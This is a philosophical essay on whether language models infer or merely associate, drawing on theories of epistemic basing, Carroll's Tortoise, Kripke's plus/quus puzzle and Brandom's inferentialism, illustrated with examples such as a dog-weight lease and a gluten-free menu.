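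Researchers dispute how much of human learning is inference. Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond (2009), in *The propositional nature of human associative learning*, argue that even conditioning in humans depends on reasoning about what predicts what. Baetu, Murphy and Baker disagree, and show that models built from standard associative parts can produce several kinds of learning that look rational. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that people also have associations. Reading "Ants are bugs" makes people quicker to recognise the word "microphone", although they infer nothing about hidden microphones from the sentence. Byrd (2019), in *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments*, warns that finding a genuine non-associative way of changing implicit bias would refute both the usual associative view and its main rival. A response can depend partly on association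 and partly on something else.

### Changing a language model's answers

A language model can change in two ways, and the test gives a different result for each.

One way to change a language model is to change its weights during training. Developers who want to remove a habit usually train the model on many examples of something else, which closely resembles counterconditioning. Suppose the training text includes an essay that proves a popular belief false. Training makes the essay's words more probable in the order they occur, and it would do the same for a badly argued essay defending the belief. The model may later make good use of the first essay, but the quality of the argument plays no role in the update itself.

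A model can also change its answer because of something in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Suppose a user writes that a grocer has dyed all his bananas blue and that Maria bought one, then asks what colour Maria's banana is. Current models answer easy questions like this one correctly, with "blue", although "banana" must have occurred with "yellow" far more often in their training text. They don't need extinction trials to weaken that association first. They will say "yellow" again in a new conversation that doesn't mention the grocer.

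So the answer can't come from a fixed link between "banana" and "yellow". The critic who says a model just gives the word that most often appeared with the last one is wrong about cases like this. But an immediate change of answer isn't enough to show that the model made an inference.

One possible explanation is that the model is simply repeating the latest colour word in the prompt, "blue". We could test this by changing the prompt to say that the grocer thought about dyeing his bananas blue but decided against it. The prompt would still contain the word "blue", but nothing in it would support that answer. Reverberi and colleagues used the same kind of control.

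A model that passes this check could still be following a more general pattern. Its training text includes many passages in which somebody reports an unusual fact and later sentences are consistent with it, so the model may have learned how such passages usually continue. Slow learning can produce this kind of quick adjustment through meta-learning, in which a network trains on many related tasks and its weights change gradually until it can adapt quickly to a new task of the same kind. Mandelbaum and Millière report that Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method to train networks to learn a new word from a single example, with only as much speech as a child might hear.

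Children do something similar. Susan Carey asked children for "the chromium tray, not the red one", when the only other tray was olive green. All of them handed over the right tray, and more than half still remembered what "chromium" meant when she tested them later. Associationists had long struggled to explain learning this fast. If meta-learning is part of the explanation, a system that revises quickly may still have acquired its abilities through association alone. Even so, it may now be inferring rather than associating, because years of slow practice could have produced an ability to infer.

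Finally, a system could respond to whatever users assert, regardless of whether they give good reasons for it. A model that accepted "the grocer's bananas must be blue because today is Tuesday" would also change its answer immediately, but it would be wrong to do so. A fair test has to vary the quality of the reasons while keeping the wording and the suggested answer as similar as possible. If the model's answers follow the quality of the reasons across many unfamiliar subjects, memorised patterns become a less plausible explanation, though never an impossible one.

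### Jays that chase cats

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general argument in 1988, aimed at researchers who hoped to explain thought with neural networks. They began by observing that anyone who can think that the angry jay chased the cat can also think that the angry cat chased the jay. A tourist with a phrase book might be able to say only one of these sentences, but nobody's thoughts seem to be limited in that way. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this feature of thought systematicity.

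Someone who can think that a jay is chasing a cat can also think that a cat is chasing a jay. One explanation is that thoughts are built like sentences, from parts that keep their meaning when rearranged. Anyone who has the concepts of a jay, a cat and chasing, and can combine them, can then think both thoughts. Associations among the three concepts can't distinguish the two thoughts, because they are the same whichever animal is doing the chasing.

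Fodor and Pylyshyn presented defenders of networks with a dilemma, without claiming that a network could never be systematic. If a network works only by association, it cannot explain why thought is systematic. If it has separable parts and rules for combining them, it is just one way of building a classical system, which manipulates symbols by rules. The symbols and rules would then explain the thinking, and the network would matter only as hardware.

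Defenders of networks looked for a third possibility. In 1990 Jordan Pollack trained networks to compress a sentence into a pattern of activity and then recover the sentence from it. The networks could turn "Mary loved John" into "John loved Mary" by working on the compressed pattern, which contains no separate piece that stands for John. David Chalmers extended the method to turn active sentences into passive ones, including complicated sentences that the network had not been trained on.

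Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that these demonstrations only show that someone can force a network to be systematic. In a classical system, they said, the same rule that allows "jays chase cats" automatically allows "cats chase jays". This seems too generous to classical systems, because a programmer could easily write a rule that allows only the first sentence. A classical system is therefore systematic only if somebody chooses suitable rules. Other critics deny that human thought is as systematic as the argument assumes.

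More recent experiments make it hard to maintain that networks can't generalise in this way. Mandelbaum and Millière cite Lake and Baroni (2023), who used meta-learning to train transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to interpret new combinations of familiar elements. The networks did so correctly, with a pattern of generalisation similar to that of humans. Lake and Baroni had trained them for this purpose, though, so Fodor and McLaughlin could repeat their complaint. The experiments show that a transformer can learn to generalise systematically, but not how reliably it does so after ordinary training on text, where the trillions of tokens may include something very close to the test sentence.

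### Whether modern networks count as associationist

At the lowest level, a neural network looks like an associationist's picture of the mind. It consists of connected units, and activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in others. But Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that such units can also compute logical functions. For example, a unit with two inputs, each with a weight of 0.6, works as an AND gate if it switches on only when the total reaches 1. Many opponents of associationism therefore accept that the brain is an associative network, as long as it runs a non-associative program.

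Training methods also have an associationist history. Edward Thorndike studied how cats learned to escape from boxes and concluded that animals repeat actions that have satisfying results. This idea led to the reinforcement learning that developers now use on language models. Mandelbaum and Millière trace this history but deny that it makes every resulting system associationist. Some game-playing programs combine reinforcement learning with a learned model of the game that predicts the result of each possible move. Mandelbaum and Millière think it might be misleading to describe such a model as a set of unstructured pairings, and they conclude that modern methods overcome some of associationism's old problems partly by giving up its simplicity.

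Mandelbaum and Millière also discuss a distinction, from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, that is easier to apply than the label. Some steps in a computation work only because of the particular contents involved. A network that has learned to connect certain shapes and textures with the word "dog" has not learned anything about cats by doing so. Other steps work the same way for any content, such as moving from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". The word-pair table from the three sentences about multiplication contains only steps of the first kind. A program that converts number words to numbers and multiplies them also has steps that work for numbers it has not processed before. This would still be true if training had produced those steps instead of a programmer.

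## Believing something for a reason

Anna and Barry are taking the same philosophy course. Both know they have done exceptionally well in their papers and exams, and both believe they will get an A. Anna believes this because of her results, while Barry believes it because he read in a fortune cookie that he would succeed. In Ye's version of the example, in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, there is no cookie and Barry just hopes he will get an A. In both versions, Anna's belief seems better than Barry's, although her evidence is no stronger.

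The difference is that Anna's belief is based on her evidence. Philosophers call the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it basing. A basis can be a bad reason. Barry's belief is based on the cookie because he treats its message as a sign of what will happen. If a brain lesion had caused his belief instead, the belief would have had no basis. The survey *Epistemic Reasons II* draws this contrast between a cause and a basis.

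Most philosophers think that a justified belief needs a good basis, and that merely having good evidence isn't enough. Suppose Barry has done well in his exams but expects a good grade only because of a fortune cookie. In the terms of *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (Korcz 1997), his belief is justifiable but not justified. He believes what his evidence supports only by luck, since he would have been just as confident if he had failed every exam, and would have expected a poor grade despite his results if the cookie had promised disappointment.

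### Causes that take the wrong route

The obvious explanation is that Anna's results cause her belief, while Barry's play no part in causing his. This explanation applies Davidson's view of reasons for action to belief. Most accounts of basing include some causal condition.

Such an account must say whether the reason has to have produced the belief or has to sustain it now. Most people who believe that tigers are native to Asia can't remember how they learned it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, some philosophers think their belief is still based on the forgotten source, while others object that nobody can be justified by a reason they no longer have. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, argues that a belief keeps its original basis until the person explicitly reconsiders it. *Epistemic Reasons II* rejects any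 definition based on how the belief originated, because people can gain new reasons for an old belief and lose the old ones. On either view, a pupil who learned a sum by chanting and has since worked it out can now believe the answer because of the calculation.

One belief can cause another without being its basis. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, I suddenly see Sylvia and believe that I see her. This rattles me so much that I drop my tea and scald my leg, and I come to believe that my leg hurts. My belief about Sylvia helps cause my belief about my leg, but it isn't my reason for believing that my leg hurts. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

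Kevin McCain has proposed an account on which a reason must directly cause the belief based on it. This would exclude the Sylvia case, since the route from Sylvia to my leg runs through a cup of tea. But if Sally infers B from A and then C from B, her belief in A is not a direct cause of her belief in C. McCain accepts that C is then not based on A, and says only that it depends on A. This is an odd way to describe a long proof, because the conclusion seems to rest on the first line as much as on the last.

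A direct link between two thoughts also isn't enough for inference. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, describes a depressive whose thought "I am having so much fun" regularly leads straight to the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. He isn't inferring the suffering from the fun, however direct the link is.

John Turri has suggested instead that the reason must cause the belief through a cognitive habit, such as trusting what one sees or reasoning in a certain pattern. This excludes the Sylvia case, since nobody has a habit of concluding that their leg hurts when they see Sylvia. But Ye imagines Joe, who always runs when he believes he is late and always notices when he is running. Joe therefore has a dependable habit of going from the belief that he is late to the belief that he is running, but his lateness isn't his evidence that he is running.

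### The lawyer and the tarot cards

Keith Lehrer argued in 1971 that a reason for a belief doesn't have to cause it. In his example, a lawyer's client is accused of eight gruesome murders, and the evidence that he committed the first seven is strong. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and he believes his client is innocent of the eighth because the cards indicate it. He then goes back through the evidence and finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. He sees that the argument is sound, but he, like everyone else, badly wants a single culprit for all eight murders, and only his faith in the cards is strong enough to overcome that feeling.

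Lehrer thought that the argument still gives the lawyer knowledge. If Lehrer is right, the lawyer's belief is based on an argument that has no part in producing or sustaining it, and the causal accounts are wrong.

Alvin Goldman found the example unconvincing, because a man who bases his belief only on the cards doesn't seem to know anything. Robert Audi added that the lawyer would have believed his client guilty if the cards had come out the other way, and would have believed him innocent even if he had been guilty. We made the same complaints about Barry. Korcz replies that we can suppose the cards are completely reliable and that the lawyer knows this. That removes the luck, but it also makes the cards excellent evidence. We can then explain why his belief is justified without supposing that it rests on the argument.

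*Epistemic Reasons II* points out that Lehrer's example works only if the argument makes no difference to whether the lawyer holds the belief. That is hard to imagine of someone who has just followed a proof and seen that it is sound. If we can imagine it, the argument looks like something he could say in court rather than his reason for believing. I adopt Goldman's verdict below only because it is more common, and some philosophers still share Lehrer's intuition.

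### If the reason went away

We could ask whether someone would lose the belief if they lost the reason, instead of looking at the causal route. If they had both failed their exams, Anna would not expect an A, but Barry still would. This test goes wrong when someone has two good reasons that are each enough, because the belief would survive the loss of either. Similarly, a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the middle stays up if we remove the fifth, although that leg could also hold it up alone. The test also fails to exclude the spilled tea case, because I would not have come to believe that my leg hurt if I had not believed that I saw Sylvia.

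On this simple test, the lawyer's belief isn't based on the sound argument, since he would keep the belief without it. Marshall Swain wanted the opposite result. He claimed that if the cards had not caused the belief, but the lawyer had still had the argument and still believed his client was innocent, the argument would have caused the belief. For Swain, that is enough to make the argument a basis for the belief.

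Joseph Tolliver objected with the example of a pendulum. The time $T$ that a pendulum takes to swing out and back depends on its length $L$ and the strength of gravity $g$:

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}.$$

A student measures a pendulum, finds that it is one metre long, and calculates that it takes about two seconds to swing back and forth. Her belief about the time is based on her belief about the length, not the other way round. According to Tolliver, if she had held both beliefs without measuring anything, her belief about the time would have caused her belief about the length, because the formula works in both directions. Swain's definition therefore seems to make each belief a basis for the other.

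More recent accounts use dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in certain ways. In the version Blake-Turner sets out in *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons*, a person who treats something as a reason tends to cite it when asked, and to give up the belief on learning that the reason is false or doesn't support it. This handles the spilled tea example well. If I learned that the woman was really Sylvia's twin, I would stop believing I had seen Sylvia, but I would be just as sure about my leg. If Joe finds that his watch is an hour fast, he may slow down, but he won't doubt that he has been running.

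The lawyer shows only some of these tendencies. He might cite the argument if asked for his reason, but he would still believe that his client was innocent if the prosecutor found a flaw in it. Anyone who defines basing by dispositions has to decide which of them matter most, and being willing to give up the belief when the argument fails seems more important than being willing to cite the argument. Boghossian makes the related point that citing a reason may be very good evidence that someone believes something for that reason, but it can't be what makes this true.

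Having the right disposition is still not enough. Suppose a fragile vase falls, and a demon shatters it with a ray at the moment it hits the floor. The vase was fragile and it broke, but its breaking didn't manifest its fragility. Similarly, I might be disposed to draw a conclusion from my evidence but come to believe it because of a blow to the head. The belief has to manifest the disposition, and Blake-Turner concedes that explaining "manifest" may require solving the problem of deviant chains again. It would at least be a more general problem, which applies to vases as well as beliefs.

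### Seeing a reason as support

Doxastic accounts, from the Greek word for belief, say that a belief rests on a reason when the person believes that the reason supports it. In the spilled tea example, I don't believe that seeing Sylvia is evidence that my leg hurts, so my belief that it hurts doesn't rest on seeing her. The lawyer does believe that the argument supports his client's innocence, so his belief rests on the argument, as Lehrer wanted.

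Barry is a harder case for a purely doxastic account. He could admit that his results are strong evidence of an A and still believe it only because of the cookie. His belief would then, on that account, have the same basis as Anna's. In a more extreme case from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ezekiel believes whatever his cult leader tells him, including that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. On a purely doxastic account, even his belief about what he had for breakfast would rest on his belief in God, which would be strange.

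Ye therefore combines the two approaches. On Ye's account, Anna's belief rests on her results if they cause it, and if they are able to cause it because she believes that they support it. Ye compares this to moving a computer mouse. The user's hand triggers the movement of the cursor, and the engineers who built the computer made it so that the hand has this effect. Similarly, Anna's results trigger her conclusion, and her belief about what they show explains why they do. My belief that my leg hurts doesn't rest on my belief that I see Sylvia, because I don't think that seeing her supports it. The lawyer's belief rests on the cards, which cause it because he thinks they support it, and not on his sound argument, which doesn't cause it.

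Someone can reason badly from good premises to the right conclusion. In one example, Susan sees that it is raining and knows that either it isn't raining or the street is wet. She concludes that the street is wet, but only because she thinks that any conclusion follows from these two premises. Ye says that she bases her belief on good reasons but does so improperly, because her belief about what those reasons support isn't justified.

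### The taking condition and the Tortoise

Boghossian thinks that inference always involves seeing support in this way. Under his taking condition, a thinker infers something only if she takes her premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. The depressive doesn't meet the condition, because he doesn't take his fun to show that others are suffering.

The condition also explains why nobody can simply infer Fermat's Last Theorem from the basic axioms of arithmetic. Someone could recite the axioms and then assert the theorem, but without the proof an ordinary person has no way of seeing the axioms as support for it. Boghossian doesn't claim to have solved the problem of deviant chains, since taking the premises to support the conclusion must itself cause the conclusion in the right way.

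It is hard to say what taking is. Consider an argument with two premises, which is Boghossian's own example:

1. It rained last night.
2. If it rained last night, the streets are wet.
3. So the streets are wet.

Perhaps I take the premises to support the conclusion by believing a further claim:

4. If (1) and (2) are true, then (3) is true.

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) showed why this can't be just another premise. His characters discuss an argument from Euclid about the sides of a triangle, but the argument about the streets raises the same problem. The Tortoise accepts (1) and (2) and challenges Achilles to make him accept (3). Achilles asks him to accept (4), and the Tortoise agrees, provided Achilles writes it down with the other premises. He still doesn't accept (3), so Achilles asks him to accept that if (1), (2) and (4) are true, then (3) is true. The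 Tortoise has him write that down too. When the narrator returns months later, the notebook is nearly full and the Tortoise still hasn't drawn the conclusion.

Achilles writes down only true statements. His problem is that accepting another one is different from inferring the conclusion from the premises.

We could say that (4) stays in the background and isn't a premise. Boghossian objects that this explanation of inference is circular, because a premise is just a belief on which the conclusion is based, and basing is part of inference. Ye can answer that the premises trigger the conclusion, while the belief about support explains why they can. But beliefs about support may need reasons too. Ye stops that regress with basic beliefs, such as the belief that this pattern of argument is valid, which people can justifiably hold without further reasons.

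Another possibility is that taking the premises to support the conclusion consists in following a rule, such as concluding Q from "P" and "if P then Q". This would explain why Boghossian can apply the same pattern to statements about an exotic kind of space-time that he barely understands. But suppose I have a rule of answering every email as soon as it arrives. I know the rule, notice that an email has come, and infer that I should answer it. If every inference requires following a rule, and following a rule always requires an inference, I can never make a first inference.

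The regress wouldn't start if following a rule were only a disposition to think in accordance with it. Boghossian rejects this view, partly because such rules cover sentences too long for anyone to read, but mainly because the view seems to turn inference back into one thought causing another. He concludes that we can't explain rule-following in simpler terms. *Epistemic Reasons II* suggests appealing to competence instead. A person's competence in English extends to sentences she will never have time to hear, and her slips of the tongue don't show that she lacks it. Someone who draws a conclusion by exercising a competence to follow a logical rule would thereby take the premises to support it, though this account leaves competence itself unexplained.

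Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer a less mysterious proposal. They argue that some rules are built into the mind's architecture, so that it moves from premises to conclusion without consulting a statement of the rule. In their view this is enough for implicit taking, while explicit taking also requires a disposition to endorse the inference. This seems the right kind of answer to the Tortoise, since every reasoner must at some point draw a conclusion without another statement permitting it. A calculator's circuits also work this way, so the proposal might count more machines as reasoners than Boghossian would accept.

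Wright (2012) recommends dropping the taking condition, and points out that people also infer things from suppositions they don't believe, for example to see whether a supposition leads to something false. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) proposes a different test. An account of inference, whether or not it mentions taking, should explain why it is odd to say "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so". The test is modelled on the similar oddity of saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it is".

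### Children, cats and tennis players

In an example from Boghossian, Luke is playing hide-and-seek with Drew and sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree. Luke thinks that Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke is clearly reasoning, although he may have no concept of a premise, or of one belief justifying another. Boghossian therefore thinks that taking premises to support a conclusion can't require an explicit belief about the relation between them.

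Ye defends the stronger requirement by making such beliefs easier to have. A child doesn't need the words "evidential support", only a rough awareness that one thing makes another likely. Ye accepts that a two-year-old who sees a tree might lack even that. In that case, Ye says, the child's belief that there is a tree isn't properly based on what he sees, just as Joe's belief that he is running isn't properly based on his being late. This is consistent, but it's a serious drawback in a theory of ordinary belief.

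*Epistemic Reasons II* offers a better option. A child can treat something as a reason without having the concept of a reason, just as a cat can treat something as prey without having the concept of prey. Whether the child treats it as a reason depends on how she uses it. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* goes further. It describes a tennis player who doesn't take his premises to support his conclusion, and asks what independent grounds anyone has for denying that he infers. On this view, inference needs only the right causal dependence between states of the whole person, not between states of some system inside him.

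Boghossian can reply that he is describing conscious, voluntary reasoning, and that fully rational people must be able to check the results of their quicker processes. He admits that the most explicit kind of reasoning, in which someone asks herself what follows from her beliefs, is not the most common. This reply justifies his focus on conscious reasoning, but it also limits what anyone can conclude about machines from his account. Philip Pettit argued in 2007 that simple robots cannot reason because they can't ask themselves whether one proposition follows from another. If reasoning requires this, then Luke probably isn't reasoning either, and neither are most adults for most of the day. A critic of machines has to apply the same standard to Luke or explain why a lower one is appropriate for him.

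### What a language model would need

Suppose a user gives a language model a lease that bans dogs over 10 kg, tells it that her dog weighs 14 kg, and asks whether she may keep him. The model answers no. The prompt contains good evidence for this answer, but the model might have given it because most leases in its training text restrict dogs, or because the user sounded worried. In that case, as with Barry, good evidence would be available but would not be the reason for the answer. We can ask what the answer is based on without settling whether the model believes it.

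On a counterfactual account, the answer must change with the evidence. If the dog weighs 8 kg, or the limit is 20 kg, the model should say yes, and if the user only changes the dog's name, it should still say no. Anyone with access to the model can run these tests. Passing them can rule out that the model ignores the lease, but a model that reaches its answer by a deviant route could also pass some of them. For example, a high weight might make the model more likely to begin with "Unfortunately", and a refusal might then be the most likely continuation whatever the lease said. Changing the weight would change the answer, much as my leg would not have been hurt if I had not seen Sylvia. Changing the limit would expose this shortcut, though it may not expose a subtler one.

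A causal account therefore requires evidence of how the model reaches its answer. Researchers would have to find internal states that encode the dog's weight and the limit, and show that the model compares them to produce the answer. They could alter the state that encodes the limit and check whether the answer changes as it should. The training history would not settle whether the model makes this comparison, since training could have produced a shortcut instead.

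Doxastic accounts add that the model must regard the lease and the weight as supporting its answer. It can easily write "14 kg is over the limit, so the ban applies", whereas Luke couldn't say as much about his premises. But Boghossian's point about people applies here too. Writing the sentence doesn't make it the reason for the answer, so researchers have to check whether the stated reason is the actual one. A better test would be for the user to add that her scales were broken. A model that treats the weight as a reason should then say that it can't tell until she weighs the dog again, rather than repeat its refusal or switch to yes.

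## Reasons as commitments that can be challenged

Priya says that the pharmacy on the corner is closed today, and her brother asks how she knows. He wants to know what entitles her to say it, not what happened in her brain or what first gave her the idea. A notice on the pharmacy door would be a good answer. If she has no reason to give, she should take the claim back, or at least say that she's guessing.

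On causal accounts of basing, Priya's reason is among the things that produce or sustain her belief. Some philosophers start instead from her brother's question and treat a belief as something a person has to answer for. Several of them conclude that language models cannot have reasons, while others conclude from the same theory that models could know what words mean.

### Placing a belief among reasons

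In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars wrote that calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing it empirically. If we say that a driver was doing thirty, we describe her, but if we say that she had right of way, we give her a standing under the rules of the road. Similarly, when we say that Priya knows the pharmacy is closed, we are partly saying that she has a right to claim it. Sellars thought that analysing knowledge entirely into facts about experience and behaviour was the same kind of mistake as defining "good" in purely natural terms.

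McDowell (2018), in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, points out that Sellars applied the idea to all thought about the world, whether or not it amounts to knowledge. When we explain what people think or do by their reasons, we show how it made sense to them. Mechanics explains an event by showing that events of that kind regularly happen. McDowell used to write as if these were the only two kinds of explanation, but he now treats mechanics as just one vivid example of explanation that differs from explanation by reasons.

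A deer that runs from a wolf is responding to something that is in fact a reason to run. McDowell accepts that the deer literally knows about the wolf. But he denies that it responds to the danger as a reason, because it can't step back from its urge to run and ask whether the danger justifies running. He thinks this takes language, since someone who can say how things are can also ask what follows from that.

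All of this is consistent with reasons being causes. Davidson argued that they are, and McDowell treats him as an ally. Davidson also held that we can't translate talk of beliefs and desires into physics, because we decide what people believe partly by asking what it would be rational for them to believe. The same event could therefore be a cause and have a place in the space of reasons.

The two approaches disagree about how much depends on what caused a belief. The lawyer who trusts tarot cards believes in his client's innocence because of the cards, but he can give a sound argument for it if the prosecutor challenges him. A causal account shows that his belief isn't based on the argument, but it doesn't establish whether the argument entitles him to make the claim in court. I think it does.

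### The parrot and the wand

Robert Brandom developed Sellars's idea into a theory of meaning called inferentialism. *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (Brandom 2018) describes making a claim as committing oneself, "exercising one's authority to make oneself responsible". To understand a claim, we have to know what else it commits the speaker to, what would entitle her to it, and what it rules out. Priya's claim commits her to saying that her brother can't collect his prescription there this afternoon. The notice on the door entitles her to make the claim. If she also says that the pharmacist is serving customers right now, she has to give up one of the two claims.

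Her brother keeps track of all this, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. His score may differ from hers. If he knows the notice is a week old, he will count her as committed to the claim but not entitled to it.

Brandom contrasts such a speaker with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot might be more reliable than most people, but it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they can't be wholly green. Brandom concludes that the parrot only labels things and doesn't describe them as red.

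In another of his examples, someone gives you a wand whose handle lights up whenever you point it at something "grivey". You find that doorknobs and cats are grivey, while dogs and microphones are not. You can now apply the word without error, but you don't know what you are saying about a cat when you call it grivey, because nothing follows from it. Coloured stickers on boxes in an attic are also mere labels until you learn that the owner put red ones on the boxes to throw away.

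We can learn from the parrot that something red is nearby, just as we could from a photocell. But if John tells us that the traffic light is red, we can also use what he said as a premise, and ask him to defend it if we have doubts. Brandom and McDowell disagree about how much of a defence John must be able to give. Brandom thinks a reliable observer can have knowledge even if only someone else can vouch for her reliability. McDowell thinks she must be aware of what entitles her to her claim, though she needn't have inferred the claim from it. For example, she can support her claim that a tie is green by saying the light is good, even though she simply saw that the tie was green.

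A language model trained only on text is almost the reverse of Brandom's parrot. It has never responded to a red thing, but given the statement that a ball is red all over, it can produce the reply that the ball is coloured and not green. (The phrase "stochastic parrots", from a well-known paper critical of language models, refers to a different criticism.) To use Brandom's theory against models, a critic has to argue that a system can reliably produce the right consequences without grasping that they follow.

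### Plus and quus

That argument usually relies on a problem about rules that Ludwig Wittgenstein raised. Saul Kripke gave the best-known version in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine that you have never added a number as large as 57. You now add 68 and 57 and get 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

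$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Plus and quus both give 52 for 40 and 12. They agree on every sum you have ever done, but for 68 and 57, quus gives 5. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but he asks what about you makes 125, rather than 5, the answer that fits what you meant by "plus".

You might answer that you learned a method. You count out 68 marbles, count out 57 more, push them together and count them all. But the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way, so that it gives 5 for any heap made by combining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles. He can do the same to any further explanation you give.

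Another answer is that you meant plus because you are disposed to say 125. Kripke objects that we have no such dispositions for numbers too long to read in a lifetime. His other objection, which matters more here, is that some people are disposed to make mistakes. A pupil who always forgets to carry will say that 68 plus 57 is 115. If her dispositions determined what she meant by "plus", she would be correctly calculating some other function, and no habit could be mistaken.

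A machine's mechanism doesn't determine which answer is correct. An adding machine with a worn gear might also show 115, and its mechanism explains why, but we call this a malfunction only because the designer built the machine to add. The weights of a neural network likewise explain its output equally well whether the answer is right or wrong.

Brandom rejects regularism, his name for the view that following a rule is just behaving in a regular way, for this kind of reason. He also rejects the opposite view, that following a rule means consulting a statement of it, because we would need another rule for applying the statement, the same problem Achilles had with his notebook. He holds instead that rules exist in a practice whose members treat what others do as correct or incorrect. A sceptic can reply that the community's past corrections are also finite and fit both plus and quus. Brandom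 can answer only that treating something as incorrect is already normative, and that we shouldn't try to reduce it to a pattern of behaviour.

Without appealing to a community, *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) distinguishes a rule built into a system's architecture from a disposition to act in accordance with the rule. A system can have either without the other. The paper also distinguishes having a rule from having a good one. Concluding "P" from "if P then Q" and "Q" is a rule, because it works the same way whatever P and Q are, but it is a bad rule. The first distinction gives us one way to make sense of a machine's mistakes. If a network contained a procedure for addition and something else interfered with it, 115 would be an error by the network's own rule. Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes the procedure one for addition, but he could ask the same about a procedure in a brain, so his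 question gives no special reason to doubt machines.

### Conforming to reasons without having any

*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* uses Brandom's criticism of regularism to argue that language models don't understand language. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, sets out the argument and endorses it. According to the argument, a model's answers conform to patterns of good reasoning, but the model doesn't treat those patterns as standards it could fail to meet. Children learn to speak from people who correct them, and correcting a child means treating her as answerable for a claim she has made, which is more than marking her sentence wrong. Developers correct models too, for example by training them on human ratings, but according to the article the models still learn only which tokens tend to occur together. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026)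 reaches a similar conclusion, that models contribute to communication without taking part in the game of giving and asking for reasons.

Sambrotta considers several accounts of what a model is doing when it writes "The pharmacy is closed". It might be speaking for someone else, as a press officer speaks for a company, but usually we can't identify anyone who vouches for the content. It might be making a rudimentary assertion, as a small child does. Sambrotta rejects this as well, because the child has partly learned the norms of inference, while the model has learned different norms, about which words go together. Sambrotta prefers to say that users engage in make-believe, treating the text as if a responsible speaker had produced it. The commentary's term for such outputs is "degenerate speech acts".

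The claim about co-occurring tokens is the weakest part of this case. It fits pretraining, but not the reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. A program that penalises a model for saying that 13 × 12 is 154 applies a standard of arithmetic. Sambrotta could reply that the model still doesn't recognise the standard as a standard. That may be right, but it would be equally true of a system that had learned in a very different way, so the argument would no longer depend on the model having learned from statistics.

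There is also a tension with an earlier paper, *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There…* (Sambrotta, 2023), which argues that following a rule isn't a matter of inner states at all. The title adapts Wittgenstein's remark that if God had looked into our minds, he could not have seen there whom we were speaking of. If the paper is right, finding only statistics inside a model doesn't show that it fails to follow rules.

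The 2023 paper gives a clearer criterion, which is that a language user must be something we can hold responsible. It argues that we can't hold current systems responsible because punishment and reward mean nothing to them. This is plausible as a claim about responsibility but much less so as a claim about linguistic understanding, because it's hard to see why being unable to suffer would make a speaker any worse at recognizing that "closed" rules out "open".

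### Mastering what follows from what

Ryan Simonelli draws the opposite conclusion from inferentialism in *Sapience without sentience* (2026). Brandom uses "sentience" for the awareness that we share with other animals, and "sapience" for conceptual understanding. Simonelli argues that a language model could have the second without the first. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. To understand a word is to master its inferential role, meaning what supports applying it, what follows from applying it and what that excludes.
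2. Writers display these roles all the time, so a system could master them by training on text.
3. So a system trained on text could understand words, whether or not it is conscious.

Marchettoni (2025) agrees that what matters is whether a system can play the game of giving and asking for reasons, and argues that the extreme complexity of neural networks doesn't prevent them from playing it.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, propose Brandom's theory as a framework for describing language models. The usual framework is distributional semantics, which explains a word's meaning by the words that tend to appear near it. Brandom's theory also explains meaning without starting from a link between words and things, and Arai and Tsugawa argue that this suits the way transformers work. They admit there are tensions between the theory and the models.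 They also suggest that truth for a language model could be a kind of consensus that human feedback during training helps to establish. This seems a mistake, because people who share a misconception will reward the model for repeating it even though it is false.

Both sides can quote Brandom. He writes that understanding what others say requires a kind of know-how, the ability to tell in practice what follows from what. If this know-how is enough for understanding, we can test models for it, and the better ones clearly have a good deal of it. But he also holds that we should explain a sentence's meaning by what people do in using it, which is to take on commitments. Simonelli's critics can therefore accept the first premise and deny that anyone masters an inferential role merely by producing the right sentences. A defender of models has to show either that know-how is enough without commitment,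 or that a model can take on commitments.

### Taking back the couscous

Suppose a user asks a language model to plan a dinner for a guest who can't eat gluten. The model suggests couscous with roast vegetables, followed by rice pudding, and says the whole menu is gluten-free. The user points out that couscous is made from wheat. The model agrees that wheat contains gluten, withdraws the couscous and suggests quinoa instead.

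Within the conversation, the model is right to give up its claim, because the user showed that it conflicted with something else the model accepts. To do this properly, the model must also withdraw whatever depended on the claim. It should take couscous off the shopping list without a reminder, but keep the rice pudding. A model that retracts whatever anyone challenges isn't keeping track of entitlements, so if the user then wrongly objects that rice contains gluten too, the model should reject the objection.

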